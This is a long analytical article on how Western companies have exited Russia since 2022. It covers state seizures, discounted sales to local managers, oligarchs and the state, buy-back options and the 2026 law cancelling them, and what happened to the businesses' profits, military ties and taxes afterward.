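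In August 2026 Putin also authorized the state to take temporary control of company property if it decides that the owner has not protected important facilities well enough, for example against drones (The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026)). Officials have wide discretion over what counts as enough protection.

On 16 October, the Russian businesses of the French flooring company Tarkett, the Belgian nappy maker Ontex and three foreign packaging firms went to Center Capital, which is owned by Marat Mirkhaidarov. He is a former deputy premier of the Zabaikalsky region and spent four months fighting in Ukraine with a Chechen battalion. The five businesses had combined revenue of 53 billion roubles, according to Meduza's *Putin hands French flooring giant Tarkett’s Russian assets to former regional official* (2026). Mirkhaidarov said the companies still belonged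 to their foreign owners and that he would return them as soon as Putin asked. He also asked journalists not to write about the transfer.

Euronews' *Россия* (2026) lists the French retailers Auchan and Leroy Merlin, the Swiss food company Nestlé and the German wholesaler Metro among the earlier targets. Between those seizures and the October ones, the Italian bank UniCredit arranged an ordinary sale of its Russian business. Ordinary sales have therefore continued alongside the seizures, so an owner can't easily predict whether it will be able to sell its business or have it seized.

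### Selling cheaply or waiting

The threat of seizure affects whether an owner sells now or waits. Suppose an owner can sell a business valued at 100 for 40 today, with the buyer paying the contribution. If the owner waits five years, the war may be over and the owner may get the full 100. But if the state seizes the business first, the owner will get 10.

On average, waiting brings in more money than selling unless the chance of seizure is above two-thirds. At the earlier maximum price of 50, that threshold was 56%, so raising the discount gave owners more reason to wait. If a sale brings in only 5, waiting is better even if seizure is certain.

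These numbers make waiting look better than it is. The business may lose value in the meantime, and owners can't freely take out its profits, because the commission has limited dividends to half of net profit since late 2022. If the owner could hope for only 60 in five years, it should sell once the chance of seizure passes 40%.

For most companies the risk has probably been well below that. KSE Institute counted 21 full exits in the last quarter of 2025, only one of them a seizure. Its percentages imply that more than 2,300 foreign companies were still operating in Russia in January 2026. But the known targets include many large manufacturers and retailers, so such a company should assume a much higher risk than average. After the October 2024 increases, some sellers reportedly asked to withdraw their applications, as one would expect from the example.

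Owners who want to leave on principle have reasons beyond money to sell early. While they wait, their business keeps paying taxes to the Russian state. If the state seizes it, they lose their say over who runs it, whereas in an ordinary sale they can at least propose a buyer. But an early sale protects that choice only if the state lets it go through, and Carlsberg had already signed with a buyer when Putin intervened.

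## Who bought the Russian businesses, and the part of local managers

When Carlsberg left Russia, it sold its brewery to two long-standing employees. Such sales are well known, but they were a minority of exits. The consulting firm Kept, which was KPMG's Russian business before the invasion, looked at more than 300 large companies from "unfriendly" countries and found that 183 had completely left by the end of 2024, 40 of them by selling to local management, according to the Kyiv Independent's *62% of foreign companies from 'unfriendly' states exit Russia amid war*. The Odessa Journal gives the number of sales to foreign buyers.

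| How the company left | Companies | Share of exits (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to a Russian business | 103 | 56% |
| Sold to local management | 40 | 22% |
| Left a joint venture with a Russian partner | 17 | 9% |
| Closed or suspended operations | 14 | 8% |
| Sold to a foreign buyer | 9 | 5% |

Some sales could reasonably go in either of the top two rows, because a consortium led by managers can include outsiders who put up most of the money. Reuters' *Factbox-Companies sell their businesses in Russia* includes two sales to groups led by managers. British American Tobacco sold to a consortium led by local managers, and the Dutch parent of the internet company Yandex sold its Russian assets for 475 billion roubles to a manager-led group of investors.

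KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has a much higher total. Its *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026) reports 565 full exits by July 2026. The later date explains only part of the gap, because KSE had already counted 472 when Kept's figures came out in March 2025. Kept included only companies with significant assets in Russia and annual revenue there of at least 1 billion roubles, or about $12 million. KSE tracks about 4,300 companies and organisations of all sizes from 112 countries.

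The percentages are even further apart. Kept found that 62% of its sample had left, while KSE's 565 exits are 13.1% of its database, which also includes sports associations, travel companies and firms that never had an office in Russia. KSE prefers to compare exits with the roughly 1,646 foreign groups known to have earned revenue through Russian subsidiaries, and about 34% of those have left.

KSE's digest doesn't split the 565 by type of buyer. Managers may have bought a larger share of the small businesses that Kept excluded, since a sales office costs much less than a brewery.

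About half of the exit deals between 2022 and 2025 took place in 2022, before the government commission had published any rules on price. Russia.Post's *Exits of Foreign Firms from the Russian Market Down to a Trickle* (2026) gives Kept's yearly counts as 202 deals in 2022, 111 in 2023, 63 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. One company can leave through several deals, which is probably one reason these counts add up to more than 183.

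### How managers buy a company

In a sale to managers, the senior people who run the Russian subsidiary set up a new company, which buys the subsidiary's shares from the foreign owner. Little changes at first for staff or customers, but the managers no longer answer to a head office abroad, and they keep the profits.

Few managers can afford to buy the company they work for, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Suppose a business is worth 100, including 20 in cash, and the seller has to accept half price. Leaving aside the exit contribution, the managers can cover the 50 with 2 of their own, the company's 20 in cash, and a bank loan of 28, which the company will repay out of its profits. They have then paid 2 for shares worth 52, because the company has spent 20 and owes 28.

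Their gain comes entirely from the discount. At the full price of 100, they would have had to borrow 78, and their shares would have been worth the 2 they put in. The forced discounts therefore let people with modest savings buy large companies, as long as somebody would lend to them.

A seller has several reasons to accept an offer from local managers. It knows them, and they know the business, so they need less time to inspect it than an outsider would. They want to keep the company going and will probably keep most of the staff. They are also much less likely to be under sanctions than Russia's business leaders, dozens of whom had been sanctioned by the time Western owners were looking for buyers. Selling to a sanctioned person could be illegal.

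The Russian government also gets much of what it wants, because the factory keeps running and the owners are Russian citizens who live within its reach.

Managers who want to buy the business have a reason to make it look less valuable than it is, and they are also the people who tell head office how it is doing and which other bidders are serious. Their lender may also be the real buyer. An investor who is under sanctions or wants to stay out of the news can finance the managers in return for a private promise of the shares later. The public register would show only the managers, and sometimes not even them, as with one of Baltika's two new owners.

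A seller can ask where the buyer's money comes from and forbid a resale for some years. But once the seller has left Russia, it would have to enforce the ban in a Russian court, against owners the Russian government had approved.

### VEON sells Vimpelcom to its managers

The best-documented sale to managers was that of Vimpelcom, the Russian phone company that runs the Beeline network. The seller was a holding company based in Amsterdam and now called VEON, which Telenor and Alfa Group, a Russian conglomerate, created in 2010 by merging their phone companies in Russia and Ukraine.

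In November 2022 VEON agreed to sell Vimpelcom for 130 billion roubles, about $2.1 billion at the time, to Vimpelcom's chief executive, Alexander Torbakhov, and four colleagues. Torbakhov said their offer had won a competitive process because it was the most balanced, according to TelecomLead's *Veon sells Russian business Vimpelcom for $2.1 bn*. Rival bidders at least reduce the risk that managers talk the price down.

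The sale took ten and a half months from signing to completion on 9 October 2023. Russian ministries opposed it in late January, according to a timeline by Leave Russia, a site that tracks company exits. The commission's sub-commission approved it with conditions on 7 February, as VEON (2023) announced the next day. VEON also obtained a US licence so that American citizens could take part.

By then the two sides had changed how the managers would pay. VEON had borrowed money by issuing bonds, and Vimpelcom bought many of them from investors. In September 2023 VEON said the buyer would pay the entire price by handing over these bonds. VEON received no cash, but it no longer owed outside investors for those bonds. On the day the sale closed, TASS's *Beeline fully owned by Russian top management now* (2023) reported that Vimpelcom had acquired more than 96% of VEON bonds in Russia.

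The managers had thus bought the company with its own money, much as Telenor Myanmar's bank balance covered M1 Group's first payment. The bonds also spared VEON the difficulty other sellers had in getting their money out of Russia. According to Russia.Post, money from a sale first goes into a restricted Russian account, and the authorities let sellers move it abroad only in exceptional cases.

Vimpelcom's current ownership is less clear. At closing, VEON described the buyers as a group of senior managers. On 31 March 2025, Vimpelcom's disclosures listed Torbakhov as the sole owner of its holding company, Copernicus-Invest 3, according to Interfax's *Top manager from Alfa Group takes helm of VimpelCom's holding structure* (2025). Either the other four managers had given up their shares or they had never held any directly in that company.

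Two months later Leonid Afendikov replaced Torbakhov as head of the holding company and of two related companies registered under Torbakhov's name. Afendikov was a senior director in the office that looks after the shareholders of Alfa Group, historically Vimpelcom's main investor. Vimpelcom did not respond to questions about whether Alfa was returning to the company's governance.

Afendikov comes from Alfa, so his taking over three of Torbakhov's companies suggests that Alfa has an interest in them. Alfa might have helped to finance the purchase of Vimpelcom, or agreed to buy the shares later. His appointment doesn't prove that Alfa has bought Vimpelcom, because a person can run a holding company without owning any of it.

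Torbakhov, who led the managers who bought Vimpelcom, has also stopped running it day to day. He became chairman of the board, and Sergey Anokhin took over as chief executive in September 2024. Anokhin was previously chief financial officer of Rostelecom, the state-controlled phone company, according to Startup Village's *Sergey Anokhin*.

Like Telenor Myanmar, Vimpelcom holds records of its customers' calls and movements. The sale probably changed little about who could see them, because the same managers had already been running the network under the same Russian laws. VEON had less to fear from its immediate buyers than Telenor did from Shwe Byain Phyu, but it gave up any say over who would succeed them. Within two years, someone from outside the original group was in charge of the holding company.

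### Schneider Electric becomes Systeme Electric

Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, left much faster. It signed a sale to its local managers in July 2022 and completed it at the end of September, according to KKMP, the law firm that advised it.

The new owners renamed the business Systeme Electric. Its chief executive is Alexey Kashaev, who had spent more than 12 years at Schneider and had been its president for Russia and neighbouring countries, a region with over 7,500 staff, according to The Org's profile, *Alexey Kashaev*. At a press conference after the separation, Kashaev discussed plans to invest 2 billion roubles in production, cdu.ru reported.

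The managers didn't get all of Schneider's Russian business. Schneider also owned Electroshield in Samara, Russia's largest maker of medium- and high-voltage equipment of its type, which had made a loss every year since 2014. In October 2022 President Putin gave Acron Industry permission to buy 60% of the plant's parent company (22.5 million of its 37.5 million shares), according to Interfax's *Putin permits sale of Schneider Electric's Samara plant to Russian investor*. The managers may not have wanted a loss-making factory, or may not have been able to afford its losses, especially if they were relying on profits to repay loans.

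Systeme Electric kept a connection to Schneider, its old owner, after the sale. It sells equipment under its own brands, but according to a company description in The Org's *Igor Kholopov*, it also services Schneider products already installed in Russia as an "authorized service provider". Whether this is good depends on why Schneider left. If Schneider wanted to cut all ties with the Russian economy, the exit was incomplete. If it wanted to stop investing there without endangering people who rely on its equipment, leaving behind someone who can repair a hospital's switchboard seems right.

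The business was still operating in November 2026, when it expanded its work on digital technology with a mining university, according to CNews (2026). It is not clear which managers bought it in 2022, how they divided the shares, or whether they still own them. Kashaev, the chief executive, is an obvious candidate, but his position is not evidence of ownership.

A familiar local manager may be running a company because he bought it, because a foreign owner employs him, or because he is acceptable to the state. Meduza's *Russian units of Auchan, Nestlé, Lemana PRO (formerly Leroy Merlin), and FM* (2026) reports that Denis Voityuk, already an executive director at Nestlé's Russian subsidiary, became its head after Putin placed it under temporary management in September 2026. Putin seized the home-improvement chain Leroy Merlin at the same time, on the grounds that it came from an unfriendly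 country, even though it had already been renamed Lemana PRO.

### Are managers worse owners?

A foreign parent company can forbid its Russian subsidiary to supply the army, and the directors who make that decision live abroad. Local managers who bought the subsidiary live in Russia with their families, usually have debts to repay, and needed official approval for the purchase. If the defence ministry asks them for electrical equipment, they are less protected than the foreign directors were and have more to gain by agreeing. This is a fairly strong reason to expect worse conduct than under the old owner, even if the managers are decent people who dislike the war.

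Local managers look better when compared with other buyers. They have no political career to reward, and most of them presumably want to keep making paint or cardboard. The managers the state installed at Danone included a nephew of the Chechen leader, and it is hard to imagine the existing dairy managers being a more worrying choice.

That advantage lasts only while the managers stay in charge. If a hidden backer takes over after two years, the seller has in effect chosen an owner it never met. Selling to managers is therefore much better when the seller knows where their money comes from than when it knows only their names.

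### Renault sells to the state

In 2022 the French carmaker Renault sold its largest Russian asset, a majority stake in Avtovaz, which makes Lada cars, to the Russian state. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), an exiled Russian newspaper, the stake went to NAMI, a state-owned research institute that also acquired Nissan's plant in St Petersburg. The newspaper gives the price of the Avtovaz stake as a symbolic one euro, while Reuters puts the reported price at one rouble.

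The factories ended up with the Russian government, the worst possible owner if Renault's aim had been to keep them away from a government at war. But the sale had some advantages over a private one at half price. No well-connected businessman made a fortune from the discount, and Renault did not have to vouch for anyone's character or finances. Renault was also promised that it could buy the stake back within six years, which made the sale look more like a long loan than a gift.

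In August 2023 the Dutch brewer Heineken sold its Russian operations for one euro to Arnest, a private Russian group. Renault had also sold for a symbolic price, but its buyer was the government, so the state gained the value that in Heineken's case went to a private owner. Whether a seller takes money is therefore a poor guide to who benefits.

### McDonald's sells to a licensee

McDonald's sold its whole Russian chain in 2022 to Alexander Govor and Yury Kushner, who already ran McDonald's restaurants in Siberia as franchisees. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that both had earlier owned coal-mining businesses. They renamed the chain Vkusno i Tochka, roughly "Tasty, and that's it". McDonald's recorded a charge of $1.28 billion for leaving.

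Selling to a licensee has some of the same advantages as selling to a manager. The seller has seen how the licensee treats staff and whether it pays its bills, and the licensee can take over without much interruption. But licensees already own businesses, so they are more likely than managers to have their own money and less likely to need a secret backer. Few companies have a licensee big enough to buy the whole business.

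McDonald's was also selling restaurants, which are of little use for surveillance, whoever owns them. It therefore had less need to know about its buyers' political connections than the owner of a phone network or a maker of electrical equipment would have.

### The "New Russians"

Of the 183 companies that Kept counted as having left, more than half sold to Russian businesses. Some of the buyers were oligarchs close to Putin. Vladimir Potanin led the way among Russia's richest men by taking over Rosbank from the French bank Société Générale, which lost 3.1 billion euros on the sale. He told a business forum that foreign investors had left so much that "you just have to pick it up".

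But Mironenko, in *The New Russians*, an analysis for the news site The Bell, found that mid-level businessmen who saw a chance to move up were the largest group of big buyers. The 41 buyers in The Bell's ranking acquired Western businesses with combined 2021 revenue of $32 billion. That is a bit more than a quarter of the 2021 revenue of the companies in KSE's count of full exits, though the two lists cover different periods and don't match exactly.

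Alexander Varshavsky and his partner, Kamo Avagumyan, top the ranking. Before the war they owned Avilon, a large but not dominant car dealer. They then bought the Russian plants of Volkswagen and Hyundai, which together had sold more cars in Russia than Avtovaz.

A seller would probably find a buyer like this harder to judge than Potanin. A car dealer may have no sanctions against him, no political office and no record of running a factory. He could turn out to be a competent industrialist with little interest in politics, or he could be fronting for somebody else. As with Shwe Byain Phyu, a clean sanctions search would not settle the question.

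Mironenko argues that if the new owners succeed, they will be "forever indebted to the Putin regime", because the war and the government's rules let them buy businesses they could never otherwise have owned. This important objection applies even to buyers with no previous connection to the Kremlin. Unlike a foreign company, which loses money if the war continues, an owner who bought at half price may lose the business if Western companies return. The exits may therefore have created a group of rich owners with a personal interest in keeping Russia isolated.

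The political effect of this is uncertain. Mironenko also observes that the departures did not change Putin's willingness to fight, and there is little reason to think that the gratitude of 41 businessmen changed it much either. Their loyalty is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as whether to accept an army contract. The same argument applies to managers who bought their companies at a discount, though most of them got less.

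### Options to buy the business back

Some sellers kept a buy-back option, which is the right to repurchase the business within a set time and on agreed terms. The lawyers Filippenko and Ignatov (2026) report in *Бизнес с правом на возвращение*, an article for the business daily Kommersant, that one exit deal in five includes some way for the seller to take the business back, and that in some cases the right lasts 10 to 15 years. They name Renault, McDonald's and the German consumer goods company Henkel as public examples. VEON emphasised that its sale was a complete exit with no buy-back.

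An option to buy the business back is one of the few ways to undo a transfer to a worse owner. A company forced to sell at a discount loses little by asking for one, and having it makes a very low price easier to defend to shareholders.

A buyback option can also make the new owner behave worse while it lasts. Suppose a buyer pays 10 for a factory and the seller can take it back for 10 at any time in the next six years. If the buyer spends 30 on new machines, the seller may get them for nothing, so the buyer does best to invest as little as possible and take out the profits. An option to buy back at market value avoids this, because the buyer would be paid for the machines. According to Filippenko and Ignatov, only some of the options use a market valuation, while others use a different formula or a nominal price.

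None of this gives the seller much influence over how the buyer treats people. The seller could include an option to take the business back if, for example, the buyer starts supplying the army, but the known options were meant for returning when conditions improved. Using one in response to bad conduct would also mean owning a business in wartime Russia again, which the seller had wanted to escape.

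### Russia's limits on coming back

The government commission gradually became less willing to approve generous buy-back options. It now generally gives sellers no more than two years to buy back their business and requires them to pay its market value at that time. But these limits didn't change the deals it had already approved, including those from early in the war, which had the most generous options.

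A law that Putin signed on 4 August 2026 lets a court cancel these older buy-back options for sales made after 22 February 2022 by investors connected to "unfriendly" countries. Российская газета reports that the Russian buyer can sue, and so can the relevant ministry if the government commission permits it. The Commercial Court of the Moscow Region is expected to hear the cases.

The court has to find that two conditions are met, one about the seller's conduct and one about the economics of the deal. Conduct that counts includes publicly supporting sanctions, discrediting the Russian armed forces, suddenly stopping supplies, or publicly announcing an end to work in Russia. According to Filippenko and Ignatov, it also matters whether the seller had obvious economic reasons for what it did. The economic condition is met if the buy-back price differs from the market price by at least 25%, or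 if the buyer put in extra money or took other steps that kept the business running.

If a business is now worth 100, an option to buy it back for 60 is 40% below the market price, so it meets the economic condition. An option at 80 is only 20% below, so the buyer would have to show that it had rescued the business. Many buyers could probably argue this, since a factory that loses its foreign parent often loses its suppliers and software too.

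The conduct condition works against companies that left on principle. A firm that condemned the invasion when it announced its departure has given the court a reason to cancel its option, while one that left quietly and blamed high costs has a better chance of keeping it. Sellers may now have to choose between protesting and being able to return.

A seller that loses its option can claim compensation within a year of the ruling, though the court can refuse compensation if it finds the seller financed terrorism or extremism. In late August 2026 the economy ministry drafted rules for how the commission would clear cases to go to court, according to BFM.ru (2026).

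Renault's buyback option looks vulnerable. If Renault could return for close to the one rouble it reportedly received, the price alone would meet the economic condition. If it had to pay market value, NAMI would need to show that it had invested money or otherwise kept the plants going. Because the state owns NAMI, the government would be asking its own courts to release it from its promise.

Jin (2026) reported in July, in *Ford, Renault, Nissan и Mercedes-Benz теперь смогут отказать в обратном выкупе заводов*, that Russian owners would be able to refuse to sell plants back to those four carmakers. When Putin signed the law, Autonews (2026) wrote in its headline that the departed car brands would not get their assets back, but wrote in its summary that four carmakers still had the right to buy them back. Under the law, a buyback option is cancelled only if someone sues and wins.

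No seller appears to have used an option to return so far. Some options have probably lapsed, because those granted in 2023 with the usual two-year limit would have expired by the end of 2025 unless the parties extended them. Renault's six-year option runs until 2028.

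## What happened to the Russian businesses and their profits after the sales

A new owner can be worse than the old one by running the business badly, using it to support the army, or channeling its profits to people close to power. It can do one of these without the others. An idle car plant is a failed business, but it gives the army nothing. A well-run brewery can enrich a friend of the president without supplying the army.

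### Revenue and profit at 92 former foreign companies

The Bell compared the accounts of 92 companies that foreign owners sold to Russian buyers between 2022 and 2024. IntelliNews' *Former foreign companies in Russia lag economy despite ownership transfers* (2026) gives the main results. The last row of the table shows revenue adjusted for inflation.

| | 2021, under foreign owners | 2025, under Russian owners |
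|---|---|---|
| Net profit | 175 billion roubles | 140 billion roubles |
| Companies making a loss | 13 | 22 |
| Revenue | 2.3 trillion roubles | 2.3 trillion roubles |
| Revenue in 2021 prices (calculated) | 2.3 trillion roubles | 1.5 to 1.7 trillion roubles |

The Bell put inflation over the period at 50.2%, which would reduce 2.3 trillion to 1.53 trillion, a real fall of a third. But that rate seems to include the price rises of 2021, which were about 8.4%. Without them, inflation was about 39% and revenue fell by 28% in real terms, to 1.66 trillion. Prices are also unlikely to have risen by half, because total business turnover in Russia rose by 41.3% over the same years while GDP grew by 8.7%.

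Much of the fall came from carmakers, whose revenue dropped from 511.5 billion roubles to 35.1 billion. The other companies' combined revenue rose by roughly a quarter from 2021, which was less than inflation.

Even that growth is partly an accounting effect. The Bell attributed about 80% of the increase in retail and restaurant revenue, or roughly 146 billion roubles, to Vkusno i Tochka, the former McDonald's chain. But the chain's entire revenue in 2025 was only 143 billion, according to Russian Life's *Russia's Discounted Empire* (2026). The study seems to have compared the revenue of the chain's new operating company with that company's near-zero revenue in 2021, when four other legal entities ran the restaurants. Excluding the chain as well as the carmakers reduces the growth to about 19%.

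Companies that sell everyday goods to Russians did best. Their revenue rose by 35%, almost keeping up with prices. The former businesses of the tobacco companies Imperial Brands and British American Tobacco added 92.5 billion roubles between them, and the brewer Baltika added 63.3 billion. All three had kept well-known brands and no longer sent money to a foreign parent.

### Were the new owners to blame?

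The Bell's figures can't separate the effects of bad management from those of everything else that happened to these companies. The Volkswagen, Hyundai, Kia, Toyota and Mercedes plants stopped early in the war because they couldn't get parts. The new owners then failed to replace the suppliers, and attempts to bring in Chinese carmakers mostly disappointed. Volkswagen would also have had an idle factory if it had kept the plant and obeyed the sanctions.

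Many other companies in Russia were struggling too. The Bank of Russia's *Statistics on Financial Statements of Non-financial Corporations Sector of the Russian Federation* (2025) covers 2.2 million organisations, whose combined net profit fell 12.4% in 2024 even though revenue rose. The consulting company SBS examined 18,800 mostly mid-sized Russian firms, according to the Russian service of The Moscow Times. From 2020 to 2025, 86% of them neither increased their revenue faster than inflation nor earned a return on assets above the central bank's interest rate.

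KSE Institute found that the net income of the foreign businesses it tracks also fell, by 41% in 2025 alone, from $19.5 billion to $11.5 billion. The 20% fall over four years at the companies that were sold looks fairly mild by comparison, though the two groups work in different industries and KSE's figures are in dollars.

A fair test of the sales' effects would compare each sold business with a similar one that its foreign owner kept. Researchers have mostly studied the earlier question of which companies leave. Gurkov, Filinov and Saidov (2025), in *The exodus of Western manufacturing corporations from Russia*, found that a subsidiary's industry and size played an important part in what Western manufacturers did. A simple comparison of sold and unsold companies is therefore unreliable, because the two groups already differed before the sales.

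Some of the failures do seem to be the new owners' fault. The holding company S8 Capital, whose owner had made his money in lotteries, bought Otis's Russian lift business, and the tax service now wants a court to declare one of that business's factories bankrupt. Thirteen creditors of the former Decathlon sports shops have announced plans to seek the chain's bankruptcy. But S8 Capital also bought the Continental and Bridgestone tyre plants, and it has since sold them to billionaire Alexey Mordashov's group, according to European Rubber Journal's *Russian billionaire acquires Cordiant from S8 Capital*. An inexperienced first buyer may pass a factory on to someone better able to run it.

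A business can also make a profit after losing most of its revenue. The former Bosch appliance plant near St Petersburg made a profit in 2025 by assembling refrigerators from Chinese parts. Its revenue that year was 422 million roubles, less than 1% of its 2021 revenue of 50 billion.

Bad management mostly hurts employees, suppliers and customers. An owner that left because its taxes were helping to pay for a war might even prefer a successor that earns less. Such an owner would care more about whether the business now serves the army.

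### Plants that went to work for the army

The clearest example is Rockwool, whose Russian plants the state seized. In 2022 the plants suspended supplies of insulation to the defence industry. After the state put its own managers in charge in January 2026, they announced that supplies would resume, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* into Western companies near a Russian drone factory. The plants also gave 600 million roubles to the military.

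Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet, reported that Rockwool's insulation had ended up in Russian warships. The company replied that outside distributors had sold it and that neither Rockwool nor its Russian subsidiaries sold directly to end users. But a 2015 brochure for Russian customers had presented warships as a common use for the product. The new managers are worse on this point because they have resumed something the Danish owner had stopped, but they did not start the plants' military business.

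Plants that were sold and then took up military work are much harder to find. Toyota's factory in St Petersburg is the most suggestive case. In March 2023 it passed to the state research institute NAMI, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin's Limousine Maker Takes Over Nationalized Toyota Plant* (2023). That November a city official described plans to develop and build drones at the site, according to www1.ru's *Научно-производственный центр по выпуску беспилотников появится на месте бывшего завода Toyota в России* (2023). There is no good evidence that drone production has begun.

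Volvo's former truck plant in Kaluga started assembling trucks from Ural kits in December 2023, according to Interfax's *AMO plant in Kaluga begins operations*. Ural also makes army trucks, so assembling trucks in Kaluga could have freed some of Ural's own capacity for military orders, but there is no evidence that the army received trucks from Kaluga. By May 2025 Ural had stopped sending kits because its main factory could meet demand alone, according to www1.ru's *Everything is fine with the capacities* (2025).

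Some plants have carried on. Bosch's former power tool factory in Engels makes angle grinders and hammer drills under a new brand. Of its 210 employees, 96% worked there under Bosch, www1.ru (2026) reports.

The shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that few exist. Russia has closed part of its company register, and a manufacturer has little reason to advertise military orders that could bring it under sanctions. Armies also use ordinary products, so a tyre plant can supply tyres for military trucks without being converted.

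### Donations from seized companies

Seized companies have been more open about their support for the war, because that support is partly meant as publicity. They have given 7.1 billion roubles, about $87 million, to the war effort, according to The Moscow Times' *Seized Western Businesses Donate $86M to Russian War Effort* (2026), using figures compiled by Bloomberg and independent media.

| Former owner in control | Donation (billion roubles) |
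|---|---|
| AkzoNobel and DKC, which share a manager | 3.0 |
| CanPack | 1.5 |
| AB InBev and Anadolu Efes | 1.0 |
| Metro | 1.0 |
| Rockwool | 0.6 |

Most of the money went to the People's Front, a movement linked to Putin, which buys drones, vehicles and communications equipment for the troops. Meduza's *Russia is using seized foreign companies to funnel billions of rubles into its war effort* (2026) compares the payments with state spending on the war, which is expected to exceed 17 trillion roubles this year. At that rate, 7.1 billion roubles would pay for less than four hours of the war.

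Bloomberg says the new managers donated to show their loyalty. That seems right, and it makes these companies a poor guide to the ones that were sold, because a manager whom the president can dismiss has a stronger reason to donate than an owner, who would be spending their own money.

Foreign ownership does not guarantee neutrality either. The Belgian company Drylock still owns a nappy factory in the Alabuga economic zone, where Russia builds the long-range drones it fires at Ukrainian cities. In February 2026 the head of its Russian factories publicly thanked employees fighting at the front. The company deleted such posts after The Kyiv Independent asked about them. The newspaper estimated that the Western subsidiaries in and around the zone paid over $34 million in Russian taxes for 2025, about two-fifths of what the seized companies donated.

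### What the buyers gained

In 2023 Novaya Gazeta Europe tried to work out how much the buyers had made. Its article *The unfair share* (Тепляков) ranked the 100 largest new owners, who had taken over assets from 110 foreign companies. The businesses had net assets of 3.5 trillion roubles (35 billion euros) at the end of 2022, and the buyers' share of that year's net profit was at least 223 billion roubles (2.2 billion euros).

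Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes. Rosbank and two insurers that Vladimir Potanin bought accounted for 1.6 trillion roubles, almost half of the total. That is about 16 billion euros, but Société Générale lost only 3.1 billion on the sale. The most likely explanation is that the bank's figure includes its loans but doesn't subtract the deposits it owes to customers. If so, Potanin's gain was far smaller than the ranking suggests, and so was the total.

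The profit figure, 223 billion roubles, is a sounder measure of what the businesses earned, but the buyers did not necessarily receive it. It covers all of 2022, when many of them had not yet taken over. Novatek, a gas company, tops this ranking with 40 billion roubles, partly from Shell's share of the Sakhalin-2 gas project, which it apparently paid for only in April 2023. The total is better treated as a rough guide to what the buyers could expect in a good year.

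Novatek and the petrochemical company Sibur account for almost a third of the profit. Gennady Timchenko, a friend of Putin, is a large shareholder in both. But the most profitable energy assets would probably have gone to Russia's biggest energy companies anyway. Two experts whom Teplyakov interviewed also doubted that the state was deliberately steering businesses to insiders. One of them, the economist Andrey Yakovlev, thought the state might instead have spread the assets widely to win support among business people who had lost money because of the war.

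Some new owners don't have full control of their companies. Of 35 companies that passed to local managers, 13 had assets pledged as security. In at least six cases the pledge was to the former foreign owner, which may give that owner a say in important decisions. In five others, the managers had pledged their shares to banks, most of them controlled by the Russian state. Ilya Shumanov of Transparency International Russia said some of these arrangements could hide state control. However, banks often ask for the same security when they lend money for a purchase.

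### What the sellers lost

The *New York Times* examined the sellers' side in an investigation in late 2023. According to Kyiv Post, it called the exits "one of the biggest transfers of wealth within Russia" since the Soviet Union fell. It also reported that Western companies had lost more than $103 billion, a total it reached by adding up the losses companies declared in their financial statements, according to Ukrinform.

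Later estimates are higher. KSE's is more than $170 billion, counting write-offs, seizures, court rulings it considers unfair and exit payments. *Putin’s elite divides the spoils in Russia*, an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, cites a KSE figure of $167 billion for the first three years of the war. Most of that was write-downs, about half of which came in 2022. The Insider reported that Russian officials have claimed $300 billion for American companies alone, which is hard to reconcile with KSE's total for companies from every country.

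Most of the value these companies lost went to no one else. Suppose a company values its factory at 100 before the war, sanctions cut that value to 60, and a local buyer pays 30. The seller reports a loss of 70, but the buyer gains only 30, because sanctions wiped out the other 40.

The transfer must therefore have been well below $103 billion. The 565 companies that KSE counts as having left had $59.8 billion of capital in Russia in 2021, and some of them closed their businesses instead of selling. If buyers gained only a third of that capital, they made about $20 billion. The newspaper's description may well be right, even though its loss figure doesn't measure the transfer.

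IntelliNews' *Western companies lose hundreds of billions as Russia business presence shrinks* reports a different estimate, by the business daily Vedomosti, that Western companies gave up over $600 billion in revenue but at least $16 billion in profit. Leaving therefore cost them much less in profit than the revenue figure suggests.

### Taxes from the companies that stayed

Campaigners for exits point to the taxes that foreign companies still pay in Russia. *Corporate Complicity* (2025), which the campaign coalition B4Ukraine prepared with KSE, calculates that international firms paid at least $20 billion in taxes there in 2024 and have paid more than $60 billion since the invasion. That is well over 200 times what the seized companies have donated.

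The state is also taking a larger share of what these companies earn. In 2025 their net income fell by 41%, but their profit tax fell by only 11%, to $5.0 billion. According to KSE's preliminary figures, they paid about 30% of their pre-tax profit in profit tax, up from 23% the year before.

But the state still taxes a company after it is sold. A brewery with a new owner pays tax on its beer, wages and profits, and may even pay more profit tax if it no longer deducts fees to a foreign parent. Vkusno i Tochka, for instance, no longer pays for the McDonald's brand, which cost the restaurants 3.8 billion roubles in 2021. So the $20 billion that the companies that stayed contribute does not measure how much Russia would lose if they sold.

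The companies that have left Russia paid about $6.6 billion in taxes in 2021, according to KSE. If their taxes fell by 28%, as real revenue did in The Bell's sample, the Russian budget loses roughly $1.8 billion a year, which is under 1% of what Russia spends on the war. The state also collected about $3 billion in exit contributions from 2022 to 2024, by KSE's count, which offset a good part of the loss in those years. The true cost was probably lower still, because the estimate leaves out any taxes from competitors that took over the lost sales.

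### Did the exits weaken the Russian state?

In September 2024, KSE Institute estimated that Russia had lost $125 billion in revenue from Western companies in two years, equivalent to about 5.6% of its GDP. The estimate overstates the damage if it includes sales that moved to a new owner or a competitor. The comparison with GDP is also inexact, because GDP counts only the value each business adds, not its total revenue.

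The argument that the exits weakened Russia is strongest for industries that needed foreign parts and engineering. Car production at the former Western plants has nearly ended, and four years of effort have not revived it. This has hurt Russian industry and the plants' workers. The army has been less affected, since the defence industry grew by more than 20% over the same four years.

Russia Matters' *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2026) argues that the rules Russian officials wrote for departing companies undermined the West's attempt to isolate Russia. The evidence for this is good, since most of the sold businesses still make a profit and the forced discounts moved a great deal of wealth to Russian owners.

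Some Russian commentators go further and argue that the changes did the Russian market good. Рябова (2026) makes this case in *Вкус перемен*, an article for the magazine Expert, and Putin has called the departed companies' assets a "pretty good inheritance". Рябова's examples are beer, fast food and dairy products, which belong to the part of the economy where the new owners have done best. Even there, revenue from consumer goods did not quite keep up with inflation. The same case would be difficult to make for cars or lifts.

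Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, mocked Carlsberg after the state seized its brewery, saying that "a strong budget means help for the front". The brewery's taxes do help pay for the war, as they did under Carlsberg. The change of owner gave the state a little more control and Russian buyers a lot more money, but probably had no noticeable effect on the war budget.

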